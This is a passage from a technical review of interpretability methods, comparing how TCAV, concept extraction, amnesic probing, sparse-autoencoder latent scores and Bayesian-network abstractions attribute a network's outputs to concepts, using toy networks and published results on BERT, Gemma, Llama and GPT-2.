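In the cancelling network, let the concept be "x₁ is present". The examples have x₁ = 1, the comparison inputs have x₁ = 0, and x₂ varies in the same way in both sets, so the two sets differ only along (1, 1, 0). The output's gradient is (2, −2, 1), and the derivative along this direction is 2 − 2 = 0. As with deleting x₁, the zero is correct but hides the opposing effects of z₁ and z₂. The derivative along (1, −1, 0) is 4, but no set of examples could produce that direction because z₁ − z₂ is zero for every input.

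The table shows the scores when the class consists of the single input (1, 1).

| Network | Direction for "x₁ is present" | Derivative | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelling | (1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Either-or | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Both-needed | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |

A score of 0 would normally mean that the concept lowers the output, but it can also occur when the derivative is exactly zero. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) point out in *α-TCAV* that the score cannot distinguish a negative derivative from a zero one.

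The classifier's vector can also point in the wrong direction. Suppose two units have activations z₁ = c + n and z₂ = n, where c is the concept and n is unrelated variation, and the output is z₁ + z₂. Subtracting z₂ from z₁ recovers c, so the classifier's vector is (1, −1), and the derivative of the output along it is 1 − 1 = 0. But increasing c by 1 moves the activations along (1, 0) and raises the output by 1. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) explains that, in general, the best linear probe is proportional to Σ⁻¹Δμ, while the concept shifts the activations along Δμ. Δμ is the difference between the average activations with and without the concept, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations within each group. Using Δμ as the concept vector avoids the problem in this example.

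### How stable the scores are

Random sampling makes the zero derivative in the cancelling network unstable. If x₂ is slightly more common in one set of examples, the direction becomes (1, 1, 0.01) or (1, 1, −0.01), and the derivative becomes 0.01 or −0.01. The TCAV score can then be 1 in one run and 0 in the next. More examples reduce the imbalance, but the score still depends on its sign.

Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) found the same pattern in real networks. In *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, they prove that with N random examples, the variance of a concept vector falls in proportion to 1/N, and they confirm this with models for images, tables, text, and images combined with text. In most settings, however, the variance of the TCAV score stayed about the same as N grew. They attribute this mainly to inputs where the derivative is close to zero. For a stable score, they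 recommend dividing the random examples among several runs and averaging the results.

Schnoor and colleagues dispute this advice, because smaller sets of examples give noisier vectors. They use all the examples to compute one vector and replace each yes-or-no vote with a graded one:

score = average over x of Φ(κ · S(x)/τ(x))

Here τ(x) is the standard error of S(x) from sampling the examples, and Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals ½ at zero. If the sampling errors are normally distributed, then with κ = 1/√(s − 1) the score has the same expected value as an average over s runs and no larger variance.

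They prefer κ = 1, which makes each vote the probability that the true derivative is positive. But this choice does not stabilise the vote for a neutral concept. If the true derivative is zero, S(x)/τ(x) follows the standard normal distribution, so the vote is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With the value of κ that matches ten runs, 95% of these votes fall between about 0.26 and 0.74.

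A stable vector can still represent the wrong concept. In *Probing the Probes* (2025), classifiers deliberately built to exploit misleading correlations were almost as accurate as ordinary ones, so high accuracy is weak evidence that a vector captures the intended concept. *Concept activation vectors* (Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues, 2025) used an adversarial attack to show that the result can depend heavily on the choice of comparison examples. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) found that vectors for one concept can be inconsistent between layers, mix in related concepts and depend on where the concept appears in the image.

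### Methods that find the concepts themselves

TCAV can test only concepts that someone has thought of. Other methods extract concepts from the activations and then score them. According to Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, these methods all approximate a table of activations A, with one row per image, as

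A ≈ UVᵀ

The columns of V are concept directions, and each row u of U lists how much of each concept an image contains. The methods differ in their constraints. K-means clustering allows only one concept per image, principal component analysis makes the directions perpendicular, and non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) rules out negative numbers. Sparse autoencoders also fit this scheme. To score the concepts, one applies an attribution method to u instead of the pixels, with g(uVᵀ) as the output.

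Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) introduced *CRAFT*, which combines NMF with a measure called the total Sobol index. It multiplies the amount of each concept by a random number mᵢ between 0 and 1 and computes

Sobolᵢ = average variance of the output when only mᵢ varies / variance of the output when all the multipliers vary

If we treat each unit of the example networks as a concept, the indices at (1, 1) are 4/9, 4/9 and 1/9 in the cancelling network. The index detects the two opposing units but discards their signs. In both the either-or and the both-needed network, each unit scores 0.6, so the index does not distinguish these networks. The two scores add up to more than 1 because each includes the units' interaction.

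A classifier labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the moon as "shovel". CRAFT traced this label to two concepts, dirt and ski pants. Ski pants probably contributed because people in the training photographs wore them to shovel snow.

The main theoretical result of the 2023 paper concerns the last hidden layer, where the logit is a weighted sum of the activations. With w for the weights and b for a constant,

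logit = b + Σᵢ uᵢ(vᵢ · w)

Each concept therefore makes a separate contribution, and removing the concepts in order of contribution lowers the logit fastest. Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and a random-masking method called RISE all produce this order. The plain gradient used in TCAV may not produce it because it leaves out uᵢ, and the Sobol index may not because it ignores the sign. The proof does not apply to earlier layers, where the scores were less accurate in ResNet-50. Even in the last layer, the scores describe a network running on approximate activations, and the relative reconstruction error with NMF was 0.57 in ResNet-50.

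Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, first measure whether a set of concepts is enough to recover the predictions. They train a small network to rebuild a layer's activations from the concept values, run the later layers on the result, and compute

η(S) = (accuracy using only the concepts in S − chance) / (accuracy of the full network − chance)

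They call η "completeness", a term that elsewhere means that attributions add up to the change in output. Their method, ConceptSHAP, uses Shapley values to divide η among the concepts. In their exclusive-or example, η is 0 if any of the m bits is missing, so each bit scores 1/m.

One test used 15 kinds of shapes, five of which determined the labels. People recognised all five from the concepts this method found, compared with an average of 3.9 from those found by principal component analysis.

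For a classifier of film reviews, four concepts gave an η of 0.97. Their ConceptSHAP scores were 0.280, 0.306, 0.174 and 0.141, which add up to 0.90, although Shapley values should add up to η. Yeh and colleagues then added phrases typical of each concept to the reviews. Phrases from the first concept, direct criticism, lowered the average prediction from 0.516 to 0.103. Phrases from the second, which was more mildly negative, lowered it only to 0.364, despite that concept's higher score. They suggest that the second concept helps to identify weakly negative reviews, which the first misses.

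ConceptSHAP can also give a high score to a concept that the network never uses. Suppose z₁ = z₂ = x and the output is z₂, so the later layers ignore z₁. The direction (1, 0) still carries x, so the small network can rebuild both units from it, and η is 1.

### Readable concepts and used concepts

In that example, x is readable from z₁, but the network does not use z₁. Some probes can succeed by memorising which words have which label, so their success does not show that a concept is readable in a meaningful sense. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes control tasks, which check for this by giving words random labels and testing whether the probe learns those too.

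Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, test whether a network uses a concept by removing it. They fit a linear classifier for a property, such as part of speech, and delete the classifier's direction from the activations. For a direction w of length 1, this replaces each activation vector z with z − (w · z)w. They repeat this with new classifiers until none does noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. They then run the rest of the network on the edited activations.

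The method has two controls. The first removes the same number of random directions, since any large deletion can do damage. The second gives the network the correct labels for the property and retrains the later layers. If performance recovers, losing the property is enough to explain the damage.

Elazar and colleagues removed properties from BERT's last layer and measured how often the model still predicted the right word. All figures except the number of directions are percentages.

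| Property | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Directions removed | Word accuracy before | After removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 kinds | 92.3 (31.8) | 264 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5 (86.1) | 133 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 (59.3) | 36 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 (58.5) | 22 | 94.0 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

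Probes could detect phrase boundaries well, but removing this information did not hurt BERT's predictions. In this test, the input included the word BERT had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues masked that word, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3%, so BERT may use this information a little. Earlier layers may also have used it already, since removing phrase boundaries from the middle layers had a larger effect. Similarly, with masked words, part of speech was easiest to detect in the last layers, but removing it around the third layer was among the most damaging interventions.

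Removing a direction is a form of ablation, so it has the same problem with redundancy. The procedure removes only information that a linear classifier can detect, and it may also remove other properties that are correlated with the target. The random control can also be hard to interpret. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) found that in two of three cases, removing random directions did more damage than the original procedure. This did not happen with two more precise ways of removing information.

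Some concepts that can be read from a network's activations also affect its output. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that pushing a language model's activations along a direction for whether its answer is correct affected the output, and that erasing this direction showed the model needed it. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted probes to the directions with the largest causal effect on later layers. This lowered median accuracy at detecting concepts only from 93.8% to 90.4%, and steering the model along the probes' directions worked substantially better. So the unrestricted probes had relied partly on directions that helped detect a concept but had little effect on the output.

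## Scoring the latents of sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) learn a dictionary of directions from the activations alone, without the labelled examples of a concept that concept vectors and probes need. Researchers often choose latents, the entries of this dictionary, that are active when a behaviour occurs, but switching such a latent off or turning it up may have almost no effect.

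### Latents, directions and the error term

An SAE writes the activations z of a layer as

z = b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + ε

Each dₖ is a direction of length 1, and b is a constant. The value of latent k is aₖ, which a small encoder computes from z. In the usual designs, aₖ cannot be negative and is zero for most latents on any given token. The error, ε, is the part of z that the dictionary does not reproduce. Training keeps the error small. It also limits the number of active latents, either by penalising large values of aₖ or by keeping only the largest few (a design called TopK).

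An SAE's reconstruction error is often too large to ignore. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Pythia-70M, a small language model, and the errors accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations. Suppose a layer has activations (3, 1) and the output is z₁ + 5z₂ = 8. An SAE with one active latent, a = 2.8 along (1, 0), leaves an error of (0.2, 1). If we remove the latent and run the network on the rest of the reconstruction, the activations become (0, 0) and the output drops from 8 to 0, but 5.2 of that drop comes from losing the error. If we remove the latent and keep the error, the activations become (0.2, 1) and the output drops to 5.2. This drop of 2.8 is the latent's own contribution.

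Removing latent k while keeping the reconstruction error changes the activations by exactly −aₖdₖ. Comparing two reconstructions, one with the latent and one without, also isolates the latent, but the later layers then receive activations that lack the error in both runs.

### Three scores for a latent

The most common score measures how a latent's activation varies with the behaviour across prompts. It can be a correlation, a difference between two averages, or the slope of a linear probe that predicts the output from the latent, none of which requires an intervention.

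The second score, α = E[Δ(z) · ∇g(z)], is the first-order effect of an edit. This is attribution patching applied to latents. When the edit removes latent k, the score is minus the latent's value times the slope of the output along the latent's direction, summed over the tokens.

The measured effect comes from making the edit and rerunning the later layers:

E[g(z + Δ(z)) − g(z)]

The cancelling network shows how the first score can differ from the other two. If x₁ and x₂ vary independently, z₁ has no correlation with the output, which always equals x₂. But removing z₁ at (1, 1) lowers the output by 2, and the gradient predicts this drop exactly.

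### Why a probe mispredicts an intervention

Guo and colleagues, whose Proposition 1 shows that observed activations need not determine an intervention's effect, also work out what goes wrong when someone predicts the effect from a probe anyway. Let s = d · z be the activation along a latent's direction at the last token of the prompt, and let β be the slope of a probe that predicts the output from s. If the edit changes s by δ on average, the probe implies that the output will change by

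ρ = δβ

Comparing ρ with the first-order effect α takes three more quantities. The average edit is ū and the average gradient is γ. The vector p = cov(z, s)/var(s) lists how much each activation typically changes across prompts when s rises by 1. Then

ρ − α = δ(β − p · γ) + (δp − ū) · γ − E[(Δ(z) − ū) · (∇g(z) − γ)]

This holds because the average of a product equals the product of the averages plus a covariance, so the last expectation is α − ū · γ. Substituting that leaves only δβ − α on the right.

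The three terms correspond to three mistakes:

- The Stein residual, δ(β − p · γ), arises because a slope fitted across prompts can differ from the model's slope at each prompt. It is zero if the output is a linear function of the activations, and also if the activations are normally distributed.
- The omitted-variable term, (δp − ū) · γ, arises because the probe's slope reflects everything that usually changes along with s, while the edit may change only part of it or act at other tokens.
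- The edit–gradient covariance arises when the edit is larger on prompts where the output is more sensitive, or less. It is zero for steering that adds the same vector every time, but not for ablation, where the edit depends on how active the latent is.

Guo and colleagues give a small example of each mistake. The last column but one adds what the edit would actually do.

| Activations | Output | Edit | Probe's prediction | First-order effect | Actual average effect | Source of the gap |
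|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z = −1 or 1 | z³ | add 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | Stein residual |
| z₁ = z₂ | z₂ | add 1 to z₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 | omitted variable |
| z = 0 or 2 | z²/4 | set z to 0 | −½ | −1 | −½ | edit–gradient covariance |

In the third example, the probe's prediction happens to be right, and the first-order effect is twice as large as it should be because the slope falls as z approaches zero. The theorem shows why the two predictions differ, but only an experiment can show which is more accurate.

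### Tests in four language models

Guo and colleagues ran such experiments on GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using a published SAE at one layer of each. The SAEs had between 16,384 and 131,072 latents. The eleven tasks included recalling capitals, languages and occupations, giving antonyms, completing names, and adding and subtracting. They measured the output as the log-probability of the correct answer, rescaled within each task. They selected latents on 7,063 prompts and measured effects on 1,755 others, comparing only prompts with the same task, answer and length.

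The researchers picked latents with FDFI, a statistical method that scores how well each latent predicts the output while allowing for correlations between latents. For these latents, the first-order effect of a unit step along the direction was a few percent of the probe's coefficient. They also removed latents one at a time, at every token but the first, and compared the results with the predictions.

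| | GPT-2 | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order effect as a share of the probe coefficient (median) | 4.6% | 3.2% | 2.8% | 3.2% |
| Ablations with the right sign, by gradient | 92% | 91% | 93% | 97% |
| Ablations with the right sign, by probe | 21% | 22% | 17% | 35% |
| Correlation of gradient prediction with measured ablation effect | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.97 |

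A prediction of no change counts as wrong, which is why the probe's 17% to 35% is lower than guessing would give. The probe uses only the last token, where many latents are never active, so it predicts that removing them will have no effect. Guo and colleagues also tried probes on activations averaged over the whole prompt. These rarely predicted zero, but the first-order effect was still only 6% to 30% of what they predicted, and 16% to 54% of their predictions had the opposite sign from that effect.

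Noise in the probe's slope could also produce a large gap, since the comparison groups were small. In simulations where the true gap was zero, the median ratio was 7% to 23%, well above the observed values. The evidence for individual latents is weaker, because tests detected a gap for only 227 of 756 combinations of latent and task.

Gradients also did well in a steering test on 380 combinations chosen for their large probe coefficients. When Guo and colleagues moved the activations along each direction by a quarter of a standard deviation, the first-order estimate was closer to the measured effect than the probe coefficient was in all 380 cases. The coefficients were typically 130 to 400 times too large. Gradients are always accurate for small enough steps, so larger steps are more informative. With a step as large as the latent's maximum activation, the measured effect differed from the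 first-order estimate by more than half the estimate for 4% to 24% of the FDFI-selected latents, depending on the model. At five times the maximum, the share rose to between 65% and 74%. Even then, the estimate was closer than the probe coefficient at least 95% of the time.

One prompt was "In Turkey, people commonly speak", and Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. FDFI selected 39 latents for this task. Removing the top-ranked latent raised the probability to 0.353. Removing the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although that edit was a quarter as large, so this latent had been making the right answer less likely. The gradient predicted changes in the rescaled log-probability of 0.012 for the first removal and 0.224 for the second, and the measured changes were 0.015 and 0.201.

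The predictions were less reliable for groups of latents. On a similar prompt about Italy, Guo and colleagues removed two sets of ten latents. The summed gradients predicted increases of 0.18 and 0.32, but the output fell by 0.14 and 0.07. They chose these prompts after seeing the overall results, using a rule that required the latents selected by gradients to outperform those selected by FDFI on the task, so the example illustrates the difference between the methods but is not evidence for it.

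Better evidence comes from tests on 28 combinations of model and task. In each test, several methods were used to choose sets of up to ten latents, and each set was removed as a group on new prompts. In all 28, the sets chosen by first-order effect changed the output more than those chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe coefficients. They also changed it more than FDFI's sets in 23 of the 28, but the average advantage could be due to chance, and in Gemma-2-2B FDFI's sets had the larger effect on average. The tests measure the effect on the answer's probability, which is also what the gradient method selects for, and a large effect of this kind may not be what someone wants from an intervention.

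### What activates a latent and what it changes

A latent's name usually comes from the text that activates it. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, separate this from its effect on the output with two scores. Both start from the 20 tokens whose logits the latent's direction would raise most if it went straight to the model's output. The input score is the share of the latent's most activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, they add a large multiple of the latent on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and compute

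change in (1 − rank/vocabulary size) × probability,

where the rank and probability belong to the listed token that the model ranks highest.

In a sample of 100 random latents from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, those in the first half of each model tended to have high input scores and output scores close to zero. In the last third it was the other way round. One latent in layer 8 responded to the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 but an output score of 0.000005. Turning it up had no visible effect at first and then made the model repeat "school". A latent in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and turning it up produced fluent sentences about hair.

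Latents in the middle layers tended to score low on both. The output score measures only one kind of effect, a rise in the tokens on the list, so a latent that works through later attention heads could score low and still be necessary for a task. Arad and colleagues also replace the activations with the edited reconstruction without adding the reconstruction error back, and this omission may account for part of a score.

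The output score helped choose latents for steering. On the AxBench benchmark, keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the steering score of Gemma-2-9B from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement, but they compare against the benchmark's published SAE results of 0.191 and 0.140. Compared with their own unfiltered latents, the gain was about 1.9-fold at layer 20 and 1.2-fold at layer 31. Asking for the concept in the prompt instead scored about 1.07.

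Ranking latents by the size of the gradient alone can also mislead, because removing an inactive latent changes nothing, however large its gradient. When Tiwari and colleagues ranked latents this way, removing the top 16 flipped only 5.4% of the model's True/False answers, about as many as removing the 16 most closely aligned with the truthfulness probe (6.1%).

Tiwari and colleagues chose the most effective set of latents without using gradients. They trained a mask to reproduce the probe's reading from a few latents, taking into account both the latents' alignment with the probe and their activations. Removing 16 latents chosen this way flipped 17.6% of answers, almost as many as removing the probe's entire direction (18.1%). So a probe can help find latents that the model uses, if the selection also considers how active they are.

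Sometimes a latent points in the right direction but is never active when it should be. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) examines this in a small artificial network where the correct directions are known. The network compresses 32 input features into 8 hidden units and learned to represent 22 of the features. Bal trained SAEs with 128 latents on its activations and counted a feature as found if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with it, where 1 means the same direction. A well-trained SAE found all 22, but for two of them the matching latent was inactive in all 500 tests with the feature present, despite a similarity above 0.999. A poorly trained SAE found 18 features, and for 3 of them the matching latent was inactive in these tests.

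This happened because the network had stored some features in pairs, one along v and the other along −v. The SAE learned one latent for both, but since the latent's value cannot be negative, it responded to only one of them. Removing the latent (ablation) therefore has no effect on the other feature and gives a score of zero. But steering by subtracting the latent's direction turns that feature on, and in the well-trained SAE it moved that feature over 200 times as much as it moved the others on average.

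Bal's abstract reports a much higher rate of inactive latents, up to 77%. The figure comes from an earlier run of the poorly trained SAE, where 17 of the 22 closest matches were inactive, but only one of the 17 passed the 0.90 threshold. In a published SAE for GPT-2 small, 7 of 83 concepts had a match at a lower threshold of 0.5, and one of the seven latents was never active for its concept. Seven cases are too few to estimate how common such latents are in language models.

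### Removing latents together

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, looked for latents behind tasks that a model has to learn from its prompt, such as copying a random sequence or applying a rule about made-up words. They used Gemma-2-2B and three SAEs of different designs, each trained on the same layer with about 65,000 latents. For each task, they kept the latents that were active on at least 90% of prompts. They then removed all of these latents together at the last token of prompts that the model had answered correctly, while keeping the reconstruction error. As a control, they removed the same number of other latents with similar activation rates and strengths.

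The table gives the percent accuracy after removing the task's latents, with the average for the control sets in brackets. Accuracy was 100% before removal.

| Task | ReLU SAE | TopK SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a sequence | 95.7 (98.3) | 65.1 (95.7) | 64.3 (95.8) |
| Labelling groups of words | 76.5 (93.4) | 18.4 (93.6) | 19.9 (94.7) |
| Applying made-up rules | 71.3 (94.4) | 47.1 (95.7) | 17.9 (92.1) |
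| Translating words | 89.9 (98.7) | 72.9 (98.2) | 66.0 (97.5) |

The drops ranged from 4.3 to 82.1 percentage points and always exceeded the average control drop. As a group, these latents therefore matter to the tasks, although some of them may contribute nothing.

Removing a given latent always makes an edit along the same direction dₖ, but few latents changed the logits consistently across prompts. Latents for copying and rule-following had especially varied effects, as one would expect if they help the model output whichever word the prompt calls for. A score based on one fixed word would miss most of what such a latent does, so the log-probability of each prompt's correct answer is a better choice.

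Removing more latents doesn't always have a larger effect. When Tiwari and colleagues removed the latents that ranked highly for both the probe and the model, the share of flipped answers peaked at 31% with 96 latents and fell to 10% with all 126. The lower-ranked latents shifted the answer in the opposite direction.

Marks and colleagues arrange latents into graphs that show how they affect one another. They treat each latent and each error term, at each token, as a node. For a pair of prompts such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", they estimate every node's effect on the choice between "is" and "are" by averaging gradients over ten steps between the two prompts' activations. They keep the nodes with large effects, then estimate the connections between them in a similar way. To test a graph C, they set everything outside it to its average and compute

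faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

where m is the average output score, M is the full model and ∅ is the model with every node averaged.

In Pythia-70M, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's preference for the correct verb form, measured from the third layer onwards. It took about 1,500 individual neurons to account for half of that preference. The comparison is not quite fair, because an error node contains a vector of numbers, while a neuron is a single number.

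A graph must be small enough to inspect, but keeping it small makes it less faithful. For sentences like "The athlete that the managers like", Marks and colleagues studied a graph of 86 nodes. One pathway detected whether the main subject was singular or plural and promoted matching verbs. Another carried that information to the end of the clause. The graph's faithfulness was only 0.21, so it left most of the behaviour unexplained.

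The researchers also used latents to correct a classifier. They trained it to tell professors from nurses on biographies in which gender perfectly predicted the profession, and it learned to rely on gender. A person then inspected the latents it used, and the researchers removed those that seemed irrelevant to the profession. On balanced data, accuracy rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, and to 93.1% after some retraining. Accuracy for the group the classifier served worst rose from 24.4% to 76.0% before retraining. This is a stronger test of the latents than a graph's appearance, because the result depended on whether the person had interpreted them correctly.

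### What a score inherits from the dictionary

A latent's score depends on which other latents the SAE has learned. In the cancelling network, z₁ and z₂ are always equal, so an SAE can represent both with one latent, whose direction is (1, 1, 0)/√2. It can do the same in the either-or and both-needed networks if the two inputs always occur together. The table compares the scores at (1, 1), measured as drops in the output, for a dictionary with one latent per unit and one that merges z₁ and z₂.

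| Network | Dictionary | First-order score | Ablation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelling | one latent per unit | 2, −2, 1 | 2, −2, 1 |
| Cancelling | z₁ and z₂ merged | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Either-or | one latent per unit | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Either-or | z₁ and z₂ merged | 0 | 1 |
| Both-needed | one latent per unit | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Both-needed | z₁ and z₂ merged | 2 | 1 |

All of these dictionaries reproduce the activations perfectly. Merging hides the opposing effects in the cancelling network, but in the other two networks it makes the ablation score equal the full change.

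Splitting has the opposite effect. One dictionary may have a latent for dogs, while a larger dictionary has separate latents for large and small dogs. If each is active on half the dog pictures, each has about half the average score of the original latent, even though the network has not changed. Guo and colleagues point out that latents sharing a concept also tend to vary together, which can add to the omitted-variable term. For steering, *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that picking the latents with the highest statistical scores is not the best strategy. Latents whose directions resemble a probe's tend to steer about equally well, so the paper suggests including these split-off latents.

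In absorption, a specific latent replaces a general one on some of the inputs where the general one should be active. A latent for dogs might be inactive on Pomeranians because a Pomeranian latent already includes the dog direction. Removing the dog latent then doesn't change the network's output for a picture of a Pomeranian, even if the network relies on the fact that the animal is a dog. Bal notes that absorption occurs when concepts form a hierarchy and that changing the size or sparsity of the SAE does not prevent it.

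The training method can also distort the size of the scores. A penalty on latent values pushes all of them towards zero, including the correct ones. When Bal kept the same latents active and refitted only their values, the values rose by 22.5% on average in a penalised SAE but barely changed in a TopK SAE. Ablating a latent while keeping the error removes only aₖdₖ, so if aₖ is too small, part of the feature stays in the error.

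The latents' scores don't capture anything in the error term, so Marks and colleagues include error nodes in their graphs. Leaving out the errors of the residual stream severely disrupted the model, while leaving out those of the attention and MLP blocks did less damage. An error node with a large effect shows that the dictionary is missing something the behaviour depends on, but not what it is.

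The choice of SAE can greatly change the effect of removing latents. When Hoang and colleagues removed the latents for made-up rules in the same model and layer, accuracy was 71% after removing 78 latents with one SAE and 18% after removing only 20 with another. The gap between probes and interventions seems less sensitive to the choice of SAE. Guo and colleagues repeated that comparison with a second SAE for each of the three larger models, using latents with large probe coefficients. With either SAE, the median first-order effect was less than 1% of the coefficient.

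## Bayesian-network models of the hidden layers

A sparse autoencoder describes one layer with thousands of latents. *Abstraction and Symbolic Execution of Deep Neural Networks with Bayesian Approximation* (Berthier, Alshareef and colleagues, 2021) instead describes several layers with a handful of features each, and builds a statistical model of how these features vary together. Alshareef and colleagues use this model to give every feature an importance weight. The weight measures how unusual the recorded activations would be under the model if that feature had a slightly different value, not how much the network's output depends on the feature.

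### Building the model

A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with a table of probabilities for each variable. An arrow from A to B means that the probabilities for B depend on the value of A, which makes A a "parent" of B. Multiplying one entry from each table gives the probability of a complete set of values. Despite its name, a Bayesian network is not a neural network. Berthier and colleagues build one from a trained classifier in four steps:

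1. Choose a few hidden layers, run training examples through the classifier and record the activations.
2. Compress each layer to a few features. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the activations vary most, and independent component analysis (ICA) finds directions whose values are as statistically independent as possible. Alshareef and colleagues also try kernel PCA, which allows features that are not weighted sums of units.
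3. Cut the range of each feature into intervals, for example of equal width or with equal numbers of training examples.
4. Draw an arrow from every feature of one chosen layer to every feature of the next, and fill in the tables by counting.

For a feature in the first chosen layer, the table lists the share of examples in each interval. For a later feature, each entry is

Pr(interval k, given the parents' intervals) = examples with both / examples with those parents' intervals.

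The tables grow quickly with the number of features per layer. With three features per layer and ten intervals each, a table has 10 × 10³ = 10,000 entries, and a fourth feature per layer would raise this to 100,000. Alshareef and colleagues filled their tables from 20,000 training examples, so the largest tables had only about two examples per entry.

The diagram has no arrows within a layer and none that skip a layer. In a classifier whose layers run in sequence, each whole layer depends only on the one before, but this does not carry over to three numbers computed from each layer. Information lost in computing those numbers can still connect features that the Bayesian network treats as unrelated.

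### Scoring a feature

To score a feature, Alshareef and colleagues first compute the probability of every training example under the model. They then move the feature into a neighbouring interval in every example, choosing at random if there are two neighbours, and compute the probabilities again. The tables stay fixed. A distance d between the two lists of probabilities measures the feature's sensitivity, and a formula called a softmax turns the distances into weights that add up to 1:

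weight of feature j = exp(dⱼ) / Σₖ exp(dₖ)

The three example networks show what affects the distance. Suppose that x₁ is 1 in 90% of the inputs, x₂ is 1 in half of them, and the two vary independently. Each unit is a feature with two intervals, one for 0 and one for 1. In the either-or network, the model assigns a probability of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 to an example with z₁ = 1. Shifting z₁ to 0 lowers this to 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, a change of 0.40. Shifting z₂ does not change the probability, because its two values are equally common.

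| Network | Average change in probability after shifting z₁, z₂ (and z₃) |
|---|---|
| Cancelling | 0.328, 0.328, 0 |
| Either-or | 0.4, 0 |
| Both-needed | 0.4, 0 |

The output is not part of the model, so the either-or and both-needed networks, which have identical hidden layers, must get identical scores. In both, z₁ scores higher than z₂ only because its values are less evenly spread. In the cancelling network, the output always equals z₃, yet z₃ scores 0. The scores of z₁ and z₂ would not change if the output did not depend on them.

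### How the choice of distance changes the weights

Alshareef and colleagues leave the choice of distance open and list ten options. Their worked example uses two features from each of three layers of a digit classifier. Features are numbered from 0, so (2, 1) in the table is the second feature of the second layer. Correlation distance is 1 minus the correlation between the two lists of probabilities, and L1 distance is the sum of their absolute differences. The softmax weights follow from the published distances.

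| Feature | Correlation distance | Softmax weight | L1 distance | Softmax weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.142 | 0.141 | 150 | 0.000 |
| (1, 1) | 0.448 | 0.192 | 340 | 0.000 |
| (2, 0) | 0.332 | 0.171 | 325 | 0.000 |
| (2, 1) | 0.395 | 0.182 | 360 | 1.000 |
| (3, 0) | 0.170 | 0.145 | 276 | 0.000 |
| (3, 1) | 0.318 | 0.169 | 315 | 0.000 |

With correlation distance, the weights are nearly equal and (1, 1) ranks first. With L1 distance, (2, 1) gets almost all the weight, because its distance is 20 larger than the next one and the softmax turns that gap into a weight ratio of exp(20), about 485 million. Mean absolute error, another of the ten options, is the L1 distance divided by the number of comparisons, which was about 600,000 here. It ranks the features in the same order as L1, but the softmax gives each of the six a weight of 0.1666 or 0.1667. Adding up the differences therefore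 gives one feature almost all the weight, while averaging them gives all six nearly equal weights.

Alshareef's doctoral thesis, *A Semantic Testing Approach for Deep Neural Networks Using Bayesian Network Abstraction* (2023), replaces the softmax with a simpler formula, which divides each distance by the sum of all the distances. This removes the problem of units, so L1 distance and mean absolute error now give identical weights. The thesis repeats the worked example with the old softmax weights, but under the new formula the weight of (1, 1) with correlation distance would be 0.248 instead of 0.192.

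Under the new formula, which feature ranks first depends on the distance used. In the worked example, (1, 1) ranks first with six of the ten distances and (2, 1) with the other four. The thesis also reports weights for nine features in each of two larger classifiers. In the one for handwritten digits, a first-layer feature ranks first with correlation distance, a second-layer feature with L1, and a third-layer feature with Jensen–Shannon distance. In the one for small photographs, the last feature of the third layer ranks first by the largest single change in probability but eighth by correlation distance. The random choice of neighbouring interval probably does not explain these differences, because correlation distances were similar whether Alshareef repeated the shifts 10, 20 or 30 times. The distances measure different things, and the method does not specify which of them measures importance.

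### Why features two layers away show no effect

Alshareef and colleagues also tested how features affect one another. They shifted one feature in the recorded data, recomputed all the tables, and measured the mean squared change in each table. Shifting feature (2, 0) changed the tables of the two third-layer features by 0.0113 and 0.0081. Shifting either first-layer feature changed the second-layer tables by similar amounts, but the change in the third-layer tables was exactly zero, which they call "surprising".

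The zeros arise because the test edits one column of recorded data without running the classifier again, so the recorded values in later layers stay the same. The table for a third-layer feature uses only that feature's values and those of its parents in the second layer. Editing the first layer changes none of these values, so the new table is identical to the old one, whatever the classifier computes. In an ablation, the classifier computes the later layers from the altered activation, so a change in the first layer can affect the third.

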